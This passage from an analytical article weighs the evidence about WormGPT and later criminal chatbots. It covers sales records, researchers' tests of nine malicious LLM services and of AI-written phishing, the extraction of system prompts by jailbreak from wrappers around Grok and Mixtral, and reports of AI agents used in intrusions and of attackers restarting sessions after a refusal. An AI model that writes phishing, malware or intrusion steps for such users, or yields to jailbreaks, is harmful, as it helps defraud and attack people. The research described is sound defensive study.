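The payments also continued for about five weeks after Last announced the closure. Lin and colleagues mention the announcement but describe WormGPT as active until September. They don't say how many payments came after the announcement or how they established that the addresses belonged to the original seller. If Last owned the addresses, it is a little surprising that neither received anything in the first three weeks of sales. The dates are at least as consistent with a shop that opened after the press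 coverage. In that case some of the money, perhaps including the researchers' own payment, went to someone who delivered nothing. Two WormGPT shop sites were still online in June 2024.

### The search for real attacks

Neither the number of customers nor the revenue shows what anyone did with WormGPT. Sophos wrote that it was unknown how much WormGPT had helped with any real attack.

Lin and colleagues looked for traces of criminal chatbots in real attacks. They compared phishing emails and web pages they had generated with nine such services against 71 real emails and 36,343 real phishing pages, all from November 2022 or later. They counted a match only if the similarity score was at least 0.9, where 1 means identical. The closest email scored 0.64 and the closest page 0.84. They also checked whether anyone had submitted the malware they generated to VirusTotal, a service that scans files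 with many antivirus programs, and found no earlier reports of it.

The search could easily have missed real cases, because seventy-one emails is a very small sample and a chatbot can word the same request differently each time. WormGPT was not one of the nine services, so the search could have detected its output only by coincidence.

The prosecutors' notice in the Portuguese criminal case mentions no attack by a customer, but this is only weak evidence that there were no victims. An email doesn't normally reveal which program wrote it, so a company that paid a false invoice in July 2023 would have had little chance of finding out whether the fraudster had used WormGPT, ChatGPT or no chatbot at all.

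## What tests of similar tools and of later "WormGPT" products show

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of the original WormGPT, in which researchers gave it and other tools the same tasks and scored the results the same way. Lin and colleagues might have done so, but they never received the access they had paid for. Anyone who wants to know what the 2023 tool could do has to infer it from tests of other chatbots.

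### Nine rival services in 2023

Lin and colleagues did get access to nine other criminal chatbots and tested them in September and October 2023. They took 31 requests from screenshots in sellers' advertisements and sent each one to every service three times. Of the 31 requests, 21 asked for malicious code, five for phishing emails and five for phishing web pages.

The researchers used software to score the replies. Code had to compile, meaning that a computer could turn it into a program that runs. An email counted as readable if it scored 12 or lower on the Gunning Fog index, which estimates how many years of schooling a text requires. A web page had to work in a browser. The researchers then checked the replies that passed with detectors, using VirusTotal for code and pages and a spam filter called OOPSpam for emails. The percentages below are shares of all replies to each type of request.

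| Service | Model behind it | Code that compiled | Readable emails | Readable emails that passed the spam filter | Working web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 | 65% | 87% | 13% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003 | 57% | 93% | 27% | 20% |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 | 52% | 100% | 67% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | not given | 29% | 27% | 0% | 13% |
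| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | uncensored Llama 2 | 21% | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| MakerGPT | not given | 11% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 27% |

The tools' results varied widely, and the underlying models explain only part of the difference. EscapeGPT, BadGPT and XXXGPT all ran on GPT-3.5, yet the share of their code that compiled ranged from 5% to 67%. Only 14% of XXXGPT's replies to the coding requests contained properly formatted code, so its jailbreak probably failed most of the time. The more expensive tools weren't reliably better either. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did worse on almost every measure than Evil-GPT, which cost $10.

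WolfGPT's emails did well against the spam filter because they were short. They averaged 67 words, against 196 for the other services, so they contained fewer of the common spam words that the filter looks for. A weak model can also write a short email, so the score is poor evidence of whether anyone would believe the text. It is also imprecise, because five requests sent three times give only about 15 emails per service.

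Code that compiles may still do nothing useful. Two security professionals reviewed 30 programs that had compiled and escaped detection, and found 26 malicious and four harmless. The results were much worse when a request named a known flaw. The services wrote 50 programs meant to exploit two flaws in VICIdial, an open-source call-centre system. Of these, 22 compiled, and none worked when Lin and colleagues ran them against a real installation. Sixteen of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. A few of the attack programs did succeed against deliberately vulnerable practice software.

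Lin and colleagues also showed emails to 83 people recruited online and asked which ones were phishing. The participants identified 78% of the emails written by the criminal chatbots, compared with 69% of ordinary phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. They also called nearly two in five genuine emails phishing, so they were clearly on their guard. The survey left out sender addresses and links, which people normally check. The chatbots' emails may have been easier to spot because 77% of them urgently demanded account details or money, compared with 30% of the ordinary phishing emails. A criminal who asked the chatbots for a subtler email might have got a more convincing one.

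None of these percentages is a reliable estimate for WormGPT, which was not among the nine services. Lin and colleagues did not trace any of the nine to GPT-J, the model WormGPT's seller named, and even the same model gave very different results in different products. The failed attacks on VICIdial are still a reason to doubt Last's promises about malware, because GPT-3.5 was a much stronger model than GPT-J.

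### How to measure a phishing tool

A fraudster's email succeeds if the recipient does what it asks, which spam filters and readability formulas cannot measure. A proper trial would give the criminal tool, a mainstream model and an experienced human the same task and the same information about the recipients, then randomly assign each recipient an email from one of the three. Some people click on far more links than others, and random assignment makes it less likely that one group would contain more of these people.

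Such a trial needs a lot of people. Suppose that 10% of recipients click on one tool's emails and 15% on another's. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

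Three groups would therefore require more than 2,000 people. Telling 10% from 12% would take about 3,800 people per group, while about 25 per group would be enough to tell 37% from 74%. Kelley's single email is far too small a sample for any of these comparisons.

Realistic trials also raise an ethical problem because they involve deceiving people at work or at home. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) gives this as its reason for asking volunteers to rate emails instead of sending them to real targets.

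### Trials of AI-written phishing

The trial closest in time to WormGPT used GPT-4. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared GPT-4's emails with ones the researchers designed by hand using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a deceptive email credible. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* reports that, among 112 participants, GPT-4's emails had a click rate of 37%, the handmade ones 74%, and emails that combined the two methods 62%.

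The difference between 37% and 74% is large enough for a small trial to detect, though some of it may have come from the logo the researchers added to the handmade emails. But if GPT-4 drew only half as many clicks as a skilled human, a fine-tuned GPT-J probably did not match a skilled human either. This is the best available evidence against the idea that WormGPT wrote unusually dangerous emails, but it is indirect because nobody gave WormGPT the same task.

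Later models did better. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, tested spear phishing, which means phishing tailored to one person. Their software researched each target and wrote the email, and the profiles it compiled were accurate in 88% of cases. They divided 101 participants into four groups:

| Emails | Click rate |
|---|---|
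| Control | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated AI | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

Heiding and colleagues posted the first version of this study in November 2024, so the models it tested date from then or earlier. The AI emails clearly did better than the control emails. AI and human experts had identical scores, but with about 25 people in each group, the true difference could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

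*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports a larger comparison, made inside an educational organisation. About 10% of 702 human-written emails led to a click, and emails written by language models had similar results overall. The models did better with a topical message, but more people opened the human version of a common type of phishing email.

The largest experiment is a field study with 7,700 participants, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used people's email addresses to search for personal information and had a language model write emails based on it. According to *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the research institute behind the study, spear phishing raised click rates by a factor of 2.4. The summary's headline has the phrase "three times as effective",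 but it is unclear whether that refers to a different measure. The comparison is between personalised and generic emails, so it shows the value of knowing something about the recipient but doesn't test whether a machine writes more effective phishing emails than a person.

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested which details make phishing emails more convincing. GPT-4o wrote emails for 180 American workers, using up to four levels of information about each person's job. Each extra level raised the average convincingness rating by 2.4 points out of 100, and the odds of a participant saying they would open the link by 28%. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing, so their answers are not a forecast of real clicks. The finding fits business email compromise (BEC), which depends on knowledge of the target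 company, something WormGPT's seller did not offer.

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 senior volunteers. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. Meta AI's 91 emails drew eight clicks, Grok's 83 drew three and Claude's 22 drew one, while those from DeepSeek and GPT drew none. These numbers are too small to rank the models. The study did not include human-written emails for comparison, and the volunteers knew it was about emails, which may have made them more careful.

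In a separate experiment, Heiding and Lermen sent 240 requests for scam messages to six mainstream models. GPT-5 and Claude were the least likely to comply. The other four each complied at least 70% of the time with one or more types of request. By 2025, then, a fraudster could get such messages from several ordinary chatbots and had little reason to pay for one advertised as having no guardrails.

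### Grok and Mixtral under the WormGPT name

People kept selling such chatbots anyway, and "WormGPT" became a name any seller could use. Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, examined two WormGPT variants for the security firm Cato Networks. Their sellers advertised them on BreachForums in October 2024 and February 2025, and customers used them through Telegram.

Simonovich got access to both. Each wrote a phishing email and a script for stealing login details when asked. He then used jailbreaks to extract their system prompts, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which users normally do not see. The February 2025 chatbot identified its model as Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. A few days after extracting its system prompt, he found a new one with instructions not to reveal it. The October 2024 chatbot's system prompt included an instruction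 not to answer like the standard version of Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, and contained technical details that match Mixtral.

Simonovich concluded that one was a wrapper around Grok and, "with high confidence", that the other ran on Mixtral. Chatbots can be wrong about which model they run on, so the statement about Grok would be weak evidence by itself. The instructions are stronger evidence, because a seller who wanted customers to believe in a custom model had no reason to mention Mixtral in them. Simonovich also thought it likely that someone had fine-tuned the Mixtral version on criminal data, but he offered no evidence for this, and a system prompt could explain everything he saw.

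CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* reports that neither xAI nor Mistral responded to a request for comment, and that these tools cost about €550 a year, or up to €5,000 for a private installation. Simonovich's post gives those prices for the 2023 WormGPT and none for the newer versions that share its name.

### "WormGPT 4"

The next product to attract attention went on sale around 27 September 2025. Unit 42 calls it WormGPT 4, after its Telegram channel, which had 571 subscribers. It cost $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for lifetime access. Its developers would not say which model it used or whether they had done more than jailbreak an existing one. Unit 42 does not connect them with Last, or with the "WormGPT v4" shop that took Lin and colleagues' money in 2023.

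Unit 42's researchers asked it for a script to encrypt the PDF files on a Windows computer, and for a ransom note. It produced both immediately. The researchers called the script "functional" in the text and "rudimentary" in a caption, but did not report running it or checking whether antivirus software would stop it. To use such a script, a criminal would first have to break into the victim's computer.

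They drew much broader conclusions from these demonstrations, writing that the tool let even novices launch operations "previously reserved for knowledgeable hackers" and that its phishing emails were far more likely to get past filters and people. They tested neither claim. No novice tried to carry out an attack, and no one sent the emails to a filter or a recipient. They also said their analysis confirmed that attackers were actively using malicious LLMs, but they described no attack that used WormGPT 4.

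They also repeated Kelley's description of the original tool's emails as "remarkably persuasive", but added no new test of that tool. A script written by an unknown model in 2025 is not evidence of what a chatbot based on GPT-J could write in 2023, and neither is the output of the products built on Grok and Mixtral.

### The alleged leak of February 2026

Some sellers used public websites instead of criminal forums. SOCRadar found two that sold subscriptions under the WormGPT name. It could not verify a link between either site and the original developer, and thought each was probably a wrapper or a scam.

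In February 2026 a user of BreachForums claimed to have leaked the customer database of one of these sites, with records of more than 19,000 users. SOCRadar reports that the post listed email addresses, payment data and subscription details among the records. The site's operators did not confirm the leak. Zimmermann's *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say* relays a report by the news site Cybernews that a sample looked consistent with real user records.

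If the data is genuine, many people signed up for something called WormGPT on a public website. Some may have been curious visitors or security researchers, and having an account does not prove that someone paid or committed a crime. The number of accounts is also unrelated to the roughly 200 customers the original seller claimed.

### Where criminals got AI help in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, chatbots that write text for criminals were no longer the main concern of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), written by three NCSC officials and published on 24 November, describes attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs let a language model carry out a series of steps by itself, such as searching a company's systems for weaknesses and trying to exploit them. Their developers made them for red teaming, in which security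 staff attack their own organisation to find its flaws.

The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the officials, criminals combined the frameworks with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The resellers' business resembles a wrapper seller's, but the model's name and quality now attract buyers, and the resellers don't need to pretend that it is a custom model.

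The officials stressed that the weaknesses were old and that ordinary security measures would stop nearly all of the attacks. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quotes them as saying that the tools these agents use give the typical attacker "no new capability". They also described "an uplift in capability" from the frameworks, which work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. The two statements are compatible if the gain is in speed and scale rather than new methods of attack.

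A case described by Eric Loui, an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike, shows how little skill this can require. An attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and told an AI agent to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes, the agent found and exploited a flaw. Loui told a conference that many criminals used older open models, such as the Chinese-made DeepSeek, because their safeguards were easy to overcome, and that if a model refused, they could start a new session. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but its account describes a real intrusion, and nobody has documented one that used WormGPT.

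Criminals also use the mainstream services directly. Heiding and Lermen cite a 2025 report in which OpenAI said it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks that used its models. The NCSC's statement is of limited help on phishing because it describes break-ins through neglected systems. It doesn't establish how often people who commit BEC now use an open model, a jailbroken one or an ordinary chatbot that doesn't refuse to write a polite request for payment.
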